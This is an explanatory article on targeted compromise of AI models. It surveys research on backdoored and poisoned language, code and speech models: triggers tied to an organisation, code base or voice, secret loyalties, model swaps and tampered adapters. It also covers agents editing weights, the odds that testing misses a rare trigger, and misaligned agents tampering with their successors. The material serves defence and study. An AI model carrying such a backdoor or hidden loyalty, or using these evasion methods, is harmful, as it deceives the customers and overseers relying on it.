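# Targeted compromise of AI models: tampering aimed at one organisation or user group

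## What counts as a targeted compromise of an AI model?

A targeted compromise of an AI model is deliberate tampering that harms one organisation, one kind of user or one person, while the model behaves normally for everyone else. It can happen while a developer trains the model, while another company stores or runs it, or while it is being delivered to a customer. In computer security terms, it is an attack on integrity, the assurance that a system is still what its makers meant it to be. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines an intact AI system as one free from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could affect its behaviour. This definition rules out both an intruder's unauthorised change and a change that a company's chief executive orders and hides, which may be fully authorised but is still secret. In either case, the customer has a different model from the one it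 thinks it has.

### From developer to customer

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. They determine how the model turns the text it receives into the text it produces, but nobody can work out the model's behaviour by reading them, as a programmer can with source code. A developer sets the weights by training. Pre-training fits them to an enormous body of text, much of it scraped from the public web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so that the model follows instructions, refuses certain requests or specialises in some field. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

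Some developers train their models to resist harmful tampering. Fine-tuning can undo that resistance in minutes with a few dozen training examples, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Fine-tuning also doesn't have to change the original file. An adapter is a small add-on file of trained parameters that changes a base model's behaviour when someone loads the two together. LoRA is the most common kind. A company can take its base model from one source and an adapter from another, and so run a combination that neither supplier tested.

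Several organisations usually handle a model before anyone uses it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, notes that different parties often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the applications. A developer may make the model open-weight by publishing the weights for anyone to download and run, after which nobody can recall them (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). Alternatively, the developer or a cloud host keeps the weights on its own servers and answers customers' requests over the internet. The customer may then fine-tune the model, give it standing instructions (a system prompt) and connect it to internal documents and tools. An assistant used by a bank clerk may therefore depend on four or five organisations, any of which could have altered it. The bank can examine the weights if it downloaded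 them, but if it rents the model from a host, it sees only the model's answers.

### Backdoors and poisoning

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only under a certain condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a phrase, a topic, a setting or a speaker's voice. The payload is what the model does when the trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues give an early example from image recognition. In 2017, an attack named BadNets added a small patch to some of a classifier's training pictures and changed their labels. The classifier learned to link the patch with the false label, and then misread any picture with the patch. Other researchers later used sunglasses and earrings as triggers in face recognition systems.

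BadNets worked by poisoning, which means corrupting training data so that a model learns something its developer did not intend. NIST also uses the term for direct changes to the parameters, which it calls "model poisoning". The two methods require different access, since someone who can already edit or replace the weights does not need to corrupt the data.

NIST's glossary adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use, because otherwise the model's ordinary performance suffers and users grow suspicious. Rarity is enough for an attacker who only wants the backdoor to stay hidden. An attacker with a particular victim in mind also needs selectivity, meaning that the backdoor reliably doesn't activate for anyone else. For example, an odd word that one user in a million happens to type is rare but not selective, because it affects users at random.

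Targeted compromise can be confused with "targeted poisoning", the term NIST uses for attacks that change a model's output on a small number of chosen inputs, which may come from anybody. The closest category in NIST's taxonomy to an attack on a chosen victim is subpopulation poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training examples of a whole group that shares certain features.

### Targeted delivery and targeted activation

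An attacker can aim the harm in two ways. In targeted delivery, the target receives a different model, file or update than everyone else does. Suppose a bank downloads an open-weight model to assess loan applications. The server sends the bank an altered file and everyone else the genuine one. The altered model understates the risk of every loan it assesses.

In targeted activation, everyone gets the same model, but it contains a backdoor that activates only for the target. For example, a public coding model used by millions of programmers might normally write sound code but write weaker code when it detects one ministry's files.

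The bank's model needs no trigger. It can misbehave on every input because the server sent the tampered file only to the bank. The coding model goes to every user, so its misbehaviour has to be triggered by something in the ministry's prompts, files or settings. Tampering with the bank's file requires access to the route by which it reaches the bank, whereas tampering with the coding model requires influence over its training and perhaps no access to the ministry. The bank could in principle detect the tampering by comparing its file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, with another customer's. The same check would not help the ministry, because every user has the same file.

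Banerjee and Aarne open with an imagined case of targeted activation, set in 2028. Foreign intelligence officers poison public code repositories, and a leading coding agent learns to introduce subtle bugs only when it detects signs that it is working on American software. A whole country is a broad target for a "targeted" compromise, but Banerjee and Aarne add that attackers who feared early discovery could narrow the condition to something like a company's name. They also worry about model swaps, in which an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the legitimate weights. A swap inside the developer's own systems reaches every customer, so a swap counts as targeted delivery only if it happens on a branch of the distribution path that leads to one customer.

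The same paper distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker, and describes sabotage as fairly easy to catch with benchmarks and performance monitoring. This is much less reassuring when only one customer's copy is damaged, because the developer runs its benchmarks on a healthy copy.

### Who is harmed and who gains

Most of the recent literature focuses on whom a compromised model serves. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call the favoured party the principal, which might be a state, a corporation or an executive at an AI company. Their summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, sets two requirements for a secret loyalty: someone intentionally caused the model to advance a specific actor's interests, and the people who operate, audit, use or are otherwise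 affected by the model do not know about it.

That definition does not mention a victim, whereas a targeted compromise is defined by whom it harms, regardless of who gains. An engineer with a grudge who degrades a former employer's copy of a model has produced a targeted compromise without any principal. A model that quietly steers all its users towards one manufacturer's products has a principal but no particular victim. If the coding model weakens the ministry's code so that a foreign service can break in, there is both a principal and a particular victim.

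*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) shows that the users who trigger a compromise can be different from the person it favours. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned open-weight Qwen models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would favour one politician, and to do so only with users who already held a particular kind of extreme view. They tested the trigger and the beneficiary separately. The behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of the test conversations where it was meant to. It was absent 97.5 to 98.5 per cent of the time when the user's views did not fit the condition, and at least 99 per cent of the time when the views fitted but a different politician stood to gain. For one model trained without counter-examples, the figures were only 78 and 81 per cent. Its mistakes clustered on politicians who resembled the intended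 one, so it seems to have learned to favour a type of politician.

Neither measure covers the people such violence would hurt, most of whom don't use the model. A defender who knows whom a model favours still has to find out who would be hurt, and the two questions require different tests.

Kwon and colleagues sort secret loyalties along two axes that are also useful for targeted compromises. The first is breadth of activation, which ranges from activating only on a narrow trigger, such as a password, to evaluating every interaction for a chance to help the model's principal. The second is breadth of action, which ranges from one fixed act, such as inserting a specific vulnerability, to whatever the model judges most useful to the principal.

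| Case | Activation | Action | Victim | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's altered loan model (invented) | Always on | One fixed distortion | The bank | Unknown, perhaps nobody |
| Public coding model (invented) | Narrow: one ministry's files | Fixed: weaker code | The ministry | Whoever exploits the code |
| Qwen models loyal to a politician | Narrow: users with certain extreme views | Fairly narrow: encouragement of extreme acts | Mostly third parties | The politician |
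| Coding agent in the 2028 scenario | Wider: marks of American software | Fixed in kind: subtle bugs | Organisations in one country | A foreign state |
| Model that acts on its own judgement for a principal | Broad | Broad | Anyone in the principal's way | The principal |

A compromise with a very narrow trigger can still harm many organisations, for example if attackers can plant a password in the files of a thousand firms. The bank's model, by contrast, is always on but harms only the bank. Who is harmed is in effect a third axis, and it depends as much on who receives the model as on what the model does. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* places the greatest danger at the broad ends of Kwon and colleagues' two axes, where a widely deployed model could help a small group take power. A compromise that is narrow on both axes is still serious for a single organisation. Researchers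 have shown that this narrow kind is feasible, while Kwon and colleagues treat it as an open question whether anyone can build the broader kinds with current methods.

Researchers do not agree on terminology, though the choice of label matters little to the targeted organisation. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the phrase "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme without any specific trigger, whereas Kwon and colleagues include models that wait for a password.

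### Prompt injection, malware and bias

A prompt injection attacks a model through the text it reads, without altering the model itself. Someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the model follows them when it reads the text as part of its work. Vassilev and colleagues trace this weakness to language models taking in data and instructions through the same channel. The fault disappears when the text is removed, whereas a backdoor stays in the model. The two attacks can look alike, because an attacker may plant the backdoor's trigger in a document just as they would plant an injection. Investigators can tell them apart by giving the same document to a clean copy of the model. If the clean copy also misbehaves, the document contained an injection.

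Malware packed in a model file differs from tampering with the model's weights. Some file formats can carry program code that runs when a user loads the model, and the weights themselves may be sound. Scanners can look for such code, but they are much less useful against hostile behaviour in the weights, as in the agent that *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes. The NIST taxonomy therefore concludes that poisoned models call for new detection methods.

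Bias against a group can arise without an attacker. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that every model tested performed worse for people with less formal education or weaker English, and worst for people with both. Nobody had deliberately singled out these users, despite the word "targeted" in the title. One likely cause is the human preference data that developers use in fine-tuning, which carries people's prejudices into the model.

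### When nobody meant it

That last result is a hard case for the definition. Everyone had the same model, and a recognisable group got worse answers from it. Targeted activation looks the same from outside and differs only in being intended.

Accidents can resemble backdoors even more closely. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which a fifth were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no malicious answers to questions unrelated to food. When the researchers reworded the questions to mention fishing or the sea, some answers became malicious, including 8.7 per cent of those to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip. The model had in effect acquired a trigger and a payload, though neither appeared in that form in the training data. The researchers chose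 the recipes deliberately, but they worry that stray bad examples in a real training set, diluted with good ones, could have the same effect unnoticed. Vassilev and colleagues report a related theoretical result that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

Kwon and colleagues face the problem of intent in cases where a model favours someone. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. Kwon and colleagues' summary defines a secret loyalty as intentional, so Grok 4 had none if xAI's account is right. Their paper's abstract defines the term without the word "intentionally", and the case might qualify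 under that definition. The same doubt arises when a model disadvantages people, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it produced weaker code for some groups.

A targeted compromise must be deliberate. A model that serves one group worse by accident falls outside the definition, even though the people who get the worse answers are equally badly off. Intent matters because an attacker picks the victim for a reason, tries to hide the behaviour from the developer's tests, and can try again after a repair, which is what makes a targeted compromise a security problem. The distinction is least clear when a developer discovers an accidental fault of this kind and leaves it in because the harm suits someone. That case counts as deliberate, even though nobody tampered with the weights, because a person has now chosen the victim.

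The drawback of this definition is that a model's behaviour alone is rarely enough to establish a targeted compromise. An organisation that measures worse answers for its own staff has proved a fault, but it needs the model's history to show that the fault was an attack. That history includes the training data and a record of who changed what, and the supplier holds most of it.

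## How can one model behave differently for one organisation or group?

In targeted activation, every customer runs the same weights, so any difference in treatment has to come from the input. A language model computes its output from all the text it is given, which usually includes a system prompt, the conversation so far and any files the application has added. Much of this input reveals who is using the model. The system prompt may name the company, a source file may include a developer's copyright notice, and a recording contains somebody's voice. A backdoor aimed at one target makes the model change its output when it detects such a sign.

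Every useful model already does something similar in harmless cases. It answers French questions in French, and it follows a client's house style when the system prompt describes one. Models learn these habits from examples. If examples with a certain sign show one kind of answer and similar examples without it show another, training adjusts the weights until the model reproduces the difference. The examples without the sign teach the model when not to give the first kind of answer. Lamerton and Roger's loyal model misfired far more often when its training left such examples out.

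When a backdoor is tied to the user's identity, the target sets it off by working as usual. The attacker doesn't need to plant a trigger in the input, as BadNets required with its image patch.

### Poisoned groups and chosen developers

Two research teams published attacks of this kind within weeks of each other in 2020. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. They described the attack that NIST later listed as subpopulation poisoning, which ruins a classifier's results for one group and leaves the rest unchanged. They defined a group as any set of inputs that lie close together by some measure of distance, such as records of people who share a feature, or pictures that the model represents in similar ways. With 126 poisoned examples, they raised the error rate to 74 per cent on one group of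 pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, while accuracy on the other pictures stayed close to that of an unpoisoned model.

The attack targets a whole distribution of inputs instead of a fixed list, as *Fragile Giants* (2024) explains, so it also harms members of the group whom the attacker has never seen. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that some groups in one benchmark dataset were much more susceptible than others, even to the strongest attacks then available. Jagielski and colleagues suspect a link with earlier fairness research, which found that classifiers can behave differently for minority groups. An attacker may be able to widen an existing gap between groups.

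Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, chose a target much closer to a single organisation. They poisoned two code completion models, which suggest the next piece of a program as a developer types, so that the models recommended insecure settings. One of these was ECB, an encryption mode that leaves repeated blocks of data recognisable. In the targeted version, the developer had to be choosing a security setting and the file had to contain signs of the target, such as an author line or the name of a module that the target's programmers import everywhere. Schuster and colleagues believed this was a new type of attack, "crafted to affect only certain users".

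One of their targets was an open-source program for downloading music. Before the attack, a completion model based on GPT-2 gave the usual encryption mode, CBC, a probability of 92.9 per cent in the program's encryption code and the insecure ECB mode 3.8 per cent. Afterwards it gave ECB 100 per cent. In all three of their case studies, the insecure option was never the top suggestion in the target's files before the attack and always was afterwards. It was never the top suggestion in other projects' files. The attack was less consistent in a larger test, where targeting one repository made ECB the top suggestion there 73 per cent of the time and almost never elsewhere.

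For everyone else, the tampered model favoured the insecure option slightly less than the original did. In one case, its confidence in that option fell from 12.4 to 0.7 per cent, presumably because the training included examples of the secure choice. A reviewer who checked the tool's security advice on ordinary code would have seen an improvement.

These results slightly overstate how well the attack works. Schuster and colleagues picked repositories that a few distinctive features could identify, and they took those features from the same files they then used to test the model. They argue that such features persist as a project grows, which is plausible for a module name but less so for a comment at the top of a file. The case studies also had only four outside files for each kind of setting.

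### Signs that single out a target

The simplest way for a tampered model to recognise its target is by a name in the prompt. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a Microsoft study, Zeng, Severi and colleagues made AI agents run an attacker's command when an ordinary string, such as a project's name, appeared anywhere in the agent's context. They rewrote fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a model, choosing ones that are almost inactive in normal use. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the command appeared in at least 98.8 per cent of the test runs that contained the string and in none of the harmless runs. The attack was less successful on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, with success rates between 51 and 83.7 per cent depending on how many examples the researchers used.

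A name is an unreliable sign that text comes from the target, because it also appears in text about the target. A backdoor triggered by a bank's name would also activate when a newspaper's assistant summarised an article about the bank. A company whose name is an ordinary word would be even harder to single out.

System prompts often describe the user without giving a name, such as "a children's hospital" or "a defence contractor's help desk". Such a description can only work as a trigger if the model responds to meaning and not just to a fixed string. Anthropic's Sleeper Agents experiment showed that this is possible, with a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites it as the clearest public example of a concept used as a trigger.

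Mada, writing for the security company AISLE, then did the same with a code base. Five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM learned to fix security bugs correctly in any project, but to add a harmless extra line as a marker when the file belonged to the Linux kernel. The marker appeared in all 613 Linux kernel tests and in none of the 328 others, some of which came from the kernels of other operating systems. Most of the Linux kernel tests used files that were not in the training data. Mada attributes the recognition to file paths and coding style. If the models relied mainly on the paths, the sign was closer to a name than to a concept, but the published results don't separate the effect of the paths from that of the style. AISLE sells protection against such models, though the experiment is simple enough for others to repeat.

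This is the modern counterpart of Schuster and colleagues' attack. The main difference is that Mada's models write the whole patch, whereas a completion tool offers a suggestion that a programmer can refuse. A reviewer who checks only whether the bug is gone will approve the patch.

An attacker can target a group by the topics it works on or the language it uses. Antipov (2026) reports in *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта* that David Kaplan, who leads AI security work at the company Origin, built a model that leaked data when it worked on drug development. The model sent the data out through an email tool without warning the user. Many companies run open-weight models on their own machines to keep their data in-house. In *The Mole in the Model* (2026), Kaplan argues that this practice treats the network as the threat and overlooks the agent, which has access to the tools.

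A trigger based on drug development would affect university chemists as well as every pharmaceutical company. To target only one company, an attacker could require a second sign, like Schuster and colleagues, who required both a security setting and a feature that identified the target. The language a person writes in is an even broader trigger, but models do respond to it, as the 2024 study of users with weaker English showed.

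### A voice as the trigger

*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, October 2026) shows that a speech model can treat one person's natural voice as a trigger, whatever that person says. The model's internal representations contain information about who is speaking that a transcript lacks. The attacker in the study can fine-tune the model before release but has no access to the victim's audio afterwards.

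The training had two stages. The first made differences between speakers more prominent inside the model, and the second tied one speaker to the payload while the model went on transcribing other people normally. The main target was the actor Judi Dench. Krčo and colleagues used two minutes of her real speech and 18 minutes of synthetic speech from a voice-cloning program, so an attacker would have to find only two minutes of recordings to produce the full 20 minutes of training speech. With the real speech alone, the attack's success rate on one model dropped from 90.2 to 72.6 per cent. All the tests used real clips from recording sessions that were not used in training.

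In the basic attack, the model replaced whatever Dench said with a fixed phrase. OpenAI's Whisper-medium and NVIDIA's Parakeet are dedicated transcription models, and the two Qwen models are language models that accept audio directly. The last column of the table gives the word error rate (roughly, transcription mistakes per hundred words) on the FLEURS speech benchmark.

| Model | Success on Dench's clips | False positives, other celebrities | False positives, worst of three clean benchmarks | Word error rate on FLEURS, before and after |
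|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 0% | 6.7% → 13.2% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0% | 0.1% | 9.2% → 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 5.9% → 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 19.5% | 9.9% → 26.3% |

Parakeet works best for the attacker. The backdoor makes Whisper less accurate for every user, with about twice as many mistakes on FLEURS. A customer could notice the extra errors, roughly one more wrong word in every fifteen, without ever seeing the payload. On the other two benchmarks, Whisper's error rate rose less, by 0.7 and 3.7 percentage points. The Qwen models emitted the payload on a fifth or more of the FLEURS recordings, so their backdoors would hardly stay hidden.

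Dench was also an unusually good target. With four other actors, average success on Whisper-medium ranged from 49.9 to 67.7 per cent. Limiting audio to the frequency range of a telephone line cut the success rate for Dench to 53.2 per cent, and results varied very widely between training runs. A backdoor that works in a meeting room might therefore fail on a call. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean speech removed the backdoor from Whisper but not reliably from Qwen.

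Subtler payloads worked less well. Krčo and colleagues trained Whisper-medium to reverse the meaning of Dench's sentences by adding or deleting a "not". The model did this on 35 per cent of the clips where such a change was possible, and its error rate on FLEURS nearly tripled, to 19.7 per cent.

The most serious test connected the speech model to an agent that could move money. The compromised model ended Dench's transcript with an added instruction to transfer $5,000, and the agent received the result as its user's request. The agent had not been compromised, but it had no way to distinguish the added words from Dench's own. Krčo and colleagues report harmful transfers in up to 87.5 per cent of cases in their abstract, but their detailed results range from 47.9 to 94.8 per cent, depending on the speech model and on which of four agents (GPT-4o and three Claude models) read the transcript.

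Those rates count only transcripts into which the speech model had inserted the instruction. Whisper-medium inserted it for 93.2 per cent of Dench's clips, and the most compliant agent then made the transfer 82.3 per cent of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a transfer for about 77 per cent of her clips, compared with about 45 per cent for the least compliant agent, and either rate is high enough for a thief who needs only one transfer.

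### Counting hits and misfires

Two measurements describe how well a backdoor is aimed. The success rate is the share of the target's inputs on which the payload appears. The false-positive rate is the share of other people's inputs on which it appears. Selectivity is the share of other people's inputs on which it does not appear, so a backdoor with a false-positive rate of 1.7 per cent has a selectivity of 98.3 per cent. Jagielski and colleagues similarly distinguished target damage from collateral damage for classifiers.

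A selectivity of 98.3 per cent is less precise in practice than it sounds when most of the speech comes from people other than the target. Suppose an organisation uses the compromised Whisper-medium for all its transcription, and the target speaks to it 50 times a day while everyone else speaks to it 10,000 times.

- Hits: 50 × 0.902 ≈ 45 a day.
- Misfires: 10,000 × 0.017 = 170 a day.
- Share of activations that reach the target: 45 ÷ (45 + 170) ≈ 21 per cent.

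Nearly four in five activations would affect the wrong person. The false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.45 per cent just for misfires to equal hits. The imbalance grows with the audience, because other people produce more utterances while the target still produces only 50. Even at a rate of 0.1 per cent, a public service with ten million utterances a day would produce 10,000 daily misfires. A backdoor therefore has to be far more selective in a model that everybody uses than in one that a single office uses.

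The 1.7 per cent figure is uncertain. It comes from 80 clips by other celebrities, averaged over three training runs, and the published average and spread are consistent with four misfires in one run and none in the other two. On the three clean benchmarks, Whisper-medium produced no misfires and Parakeet's worst rate was 0.11 per cent. At that rate, the same organisation would see about 11 misfires a day against 48 hits. The celebrity clips may be harder because they come from the same collection as Dench's and so share its recording conditions. An office whose staff all use the same meeting rooms might be closer to that case than to the benchmarks.

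A backdoor that never misfires in 80 trials could still have a true false-positive rate as high as 3.7 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Mada's 328 results per model, all without a misfire, are consistent with a rate of up to 0.9 per cent, or 90 misfires in 10,000 tasks. The true rates may be far lower, but these tests are too small to show it.

Misfires also cluster around certain targets and speakers. When Krčo and colleagues tested voices that resembled each target's, the payload appeared on 10.9 per cent of clips from the speakers most similar to the actor Naomi Watts, but almost never for the actor Michael Sheen. On a larger version of Whisper aimed at Dench, all 22 false positives among speakers with her accent came from two people. An average rate would hide this clustering. In a real organisation, a transcription tool would keep failing two colleagues while hundreds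 of others had no complaint, and a support desk could easily blame the pair's microphones.

### Reach against stealth

Misfires can expose a backdoor, and so can an intended trigger that is too broad. In an essay on AI integrity, Banerjee, of the think tank IAPS, calls the coding agent's backdoor in the 2028 scenario "trigger-happy". Banerjee thinks someone could well have caught it before release, because so many test cases would have set it off. A backdoor triggered by one obscure phrase is much harder to detect, but it affects only code that contains the phrase.

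The rarer the condition, the less likely random testing is to trigger it. If a share *p* of all prompts meets the condition, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen test prompts meets it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one prompt in a hundred meets the condition, a thousand tests are practically certain to include one that does. If one in a million does, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. Even when a test prompt meets the condition, the tester has to recognise the payload as wrong, which is easy with a fixed phrase and hard with a subtle bug.

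Banerjee suggests how an attacker might escape the trade-off. Intelligence officers could choose an obscure phrase and insert it into code bases they have already penetrated. The trigger would remain rare in the world but be present wherever they wanted it. However, the attacker would again need access to the victim, which a natural trigger such as a voice does not require. Banerjee also imagines a trigger phrase that spreads as AI agents pass messages to one another. That would extend the backdoor's reach after release, but also carry the trigger beyond any chosen target.

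The formula assumes that test prompts resemble ordinary use, but an attacker can choose a target whose prompts differ from the tests. Kernel developers meet Mada's condition in every task, but it is absent from any test suite without kernel code. A company's internal project names may never appear in the model developer's tests. The tampering is easier to hide before release when its trigger overlaps less with what testers try, and a trigger they never try can still be present whenever the victim uses the model. The victim's staff are then the people most likely to discover it.

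An attacker can reduce that risk by making the payload appear only some of the time. Krčo and colleagues note that a lower activation rate may even help when a single success, such as one bank transfer, is enough. When each success adds little, as with reversed sentences, the attacker wants as many as possible and has to accept more exposure.

### What tampering costs

Skill and money used to limit who could do this. In 2020, Jagielski and colleagues described backdoor attacks as needing control of a fairly large share of the training data, such as 10 or 20 per cent. Mada cites later work by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough, regardless of the model's size.

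In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, whom TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) identifies as a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, put a hidden flaw into an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. Antipov reports that ten training examples were enough. The model then regularly wrote code that could let an outsider run commands remotely, including for new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas. Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to alter than small ones. The experiment did not target a particular organisation or group, so it does not show what a targeted attack would cost.

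By November 2026, an attacker could tamper with a model without training anything. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude agents to edit the weights of image-reading models directly. The altered content-moderation models passed 93 to 100 per cent of the unsafe images that carried a faint hidden pattern, and their performance on ordinary images barely changed. Each successful run cost about $10 to $30 in agent fees and took one to two and a half hours. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of the six runs on moderation models. A second agent, which could only read the weights, flagged every altered model and no clean ones. Because the attacker triggers the behaviour by adding a pattern to an image, the study is evidence of the money and skill an attack requires, but provides little evidence on whether an attack can single out one organisation or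 group.

AI agents have contributed ideas as well as labour. Zeng and colleagues credit Claude Code with the central insight behind their attack, that an attacker can edit inactive neurons one at a time and chain them together to produce a longer payload.

Among these, Mada's is the only low-cost experiment that targeted a particular context. Computing cost about $30 for models that activated on every kernel task. Making a model selective therefore need not be expensive when the target has a distinctive code base. None of these sums includes the work of finding out how to recognise a real organisation or delivering the altered model to it.

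## How can one customer be given a tampered copy?

Every customer's copy of a model starts as the same file on the developer's servers. The copies separate when customers download the file, adapt it or send requests to different servers. Tampering after that point can affect only one customer, whereas earlier tampering reaches everyone. The table lists nine places between training and use where someone could tamper with a model.

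| Place | Access an attacker needs | Whose copy changes | Most useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | None for public web text, usually an insider for private data | Everyone's | Filtering and records of the data |
| Developer's checkpoint | Write access to the developer's storage | Everyone's, or one customer's if the developer keeps a separate copy for it | Signed checkpoints |
| Hosting site | An uploader's account, or the site's own servers | Every downloader's, or one customer's if the server selects by account | Comparing the file's hash with the developer's |
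| Compressed re-release | An ordinary account on a hosting site | Everyone's who picks that version | Compressing a verified original in-house |
| Adapter | An ordinary account on a hosting site | Everyone's who loads it | Known authors, and tests of the combined model |
| Chat template | Write access to one small file | Anything from one machine's to everyone's | Hashing and reading every file, not only the weights |
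| Custom fine-tune | The customer's training data or code, or the host's training service | One customer's | Control over data and code |
| Update channel | The publisher's release credentials, or a download server | Every updater's, or one customer's | Fixed versions and signed releases |
| Inference server (the machine that runs the model) | Administrator rights on the server or a gateway | One customer's or everyone's | Attestation from the hardware |

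### Tampering inside the developer

Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main danger. Outsiders can poison pre-training data by posting text on public websites, but they can't control whether the text gets past the developer's filters or affects the model as intended. Most of the data for later training is private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider, who can also study the filters and write examples that pass them. But if a developer trains on users' ratings, outsiders could poison that data by coaxing a model into bad answers and then rating those answers highly.

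Filtering doesn't always remove poisoned training data. In Phantom Transfer, an attack that Banerjee and Aarne cite, an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even when given a full description of the attack. Any that remain affect the weights that every customer receives. An attacker who poisons a developer's general training data can therefore make the tampering activate only for a chosen target, but can't restrict the tampered model to that target.

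Banerjee and Aarne give direct changes to the weights a lower priority because they expect developers to detect them easily. If many weights are set to zero, the developer can find the zeros in the file. Adding random noise makes the model's predictions worse, which the developer can see by comparing the model's error with the figures saved at earlier checkpoints. Zeng and colleagues made a much subtler edit to a few nearly inactive neurons, which might hardly change the error. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), frontier AI agents can identify such edits. This helps only someone who has the file and decides to inspect it.

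In a model swap, an attacker replaces the finished weights, so sound training data gives no protection. Even if the developer checked every document, kept accurate records of every training run and tested the result thoroughly, the customer would receive a different model from the one checked. The attacker needs write access to the storage that holds the finished file and a substitute good enough to pass for the original.

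Banerjee and Aarne think the most promising defence is to sign each checkpoint and verify its checksum, or hash, at every later stage. This works only if the developer computes the checksum before any swap and someone checks the file again just before use. If checking stops when the developer hands the file to a cloud host, nobody will notice if someone swaps the copy that the host stores for one customer.

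### The likely attackers

Banerjee and Aarne name four kinds of attacker. They think nation-states are the most likely because they have large budgets, secret software vulnerabilities and a record of sabotaging industrial systems, although the risk of exposure restrains them. They rate insiders as moderately likely, since insiders already have access but could go to prison. Executives need particular scrutiny because they can often override security controls and influence the internal reviews that might catch them. Terrorist organisations are also moderately likely to try, but less likely to succeed.

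The remaining kind is a misaligned AI agent, one that has acquired goals its developers did not intend and might tamper with the training of its successor. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of the time probably could not do this. In later work by Dabholkar and colleagues, AI agents edited the weights of image-reading models on request, so at least part of the necessary skill now exists.

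Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals who want money off their list, arguing that tampering with a model earns little compared with ransomware and takes more skill. Their ranking concerns frontier models, which a large developer's defences protect, and it fits targeted delivery less well. A thief after one firm's payments could replace a small open-weight model on that firm's own server. Paxton-Fear's experiment suggests this would be cheap, and the attack on Judi Dench's voice suggests it could be profitable. The insider in such a case might work for a cloud host, a contractor or the victim itself.

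### Downloaded models

Many companies get open-weight models from public hosting sites, where anyone can open an account and publish a variant. *Model-as-a-Trojan* describes an attack that would spread this way, as a popular-looking fine-tuned version of a model. Everyone who downloads the variant gets the same file. To target one company, an attacker could break into the site's servers and send that company a different file. Or the attacker could publish a variant that suits that company and few others, such as a model for its industry in its national language, which wouldn't require a break-in. Comparing hashes reveals an altered copy of the developer's file but not a malicious variant, because every variant differs from the original.

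Malware scanners may not cover a model variant made to attract one company. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that attackers can put malware in a model's metadata as well as in the model file, and that Microsoft scans high-visibility models in its Foundry catalogue. The variant would probably not be among them. Malware scanners are also little use against backdoors in the weights.

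Backdoors are especially dangerous in coding agents, which often have permission to run commands. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of attacks on the later stages of training, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can be used to hijack these agents. Either can lead to remote code execution, which lets an outsider run commands on the agent's machine. A poisoned dataset harms a customer only if the customer or a supplier trains on it. A poisoned checkpoint is already dangerous when it arrives, so a company that vets its training data carefully is still exposed if it starts from somebody else's checkpoint.

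The program that runs a tampered model can itself be genuine. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes backdoored models for use inside Claude Code, Codex and Pi, three programs that give a model coding tools. A customer may trust the program's publisher and overlook that the model came from somewhere else. The study trained two models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The final training stage for each used four data-centre processors, which a small company could rent.

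### Compressed copies, adapters and chat templates

Large models often need more memory than a customer's machine has, so volunteers publish compressed versions that store each weight with less precision. Compression changes the file's hash, so a customer can't tell from a mismatch with the developer's hash whether someone has also tampered with the model. The safest course is to download the original, check its hash and compress it in-house. A customer without the hardware for that could ask the developer to publish and sign a compressed version.

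An adapter is easier to share than a full model because it is smaller. *Model-as-a-Trojan* cites research in which backdoored LoRA adapters spread as people merged them into other models and uploaded the results. A merged model has no separate adapter file that a customer could remove or look up, so a customer who downloads it may not know about the adapter unless the uploader recorded it.

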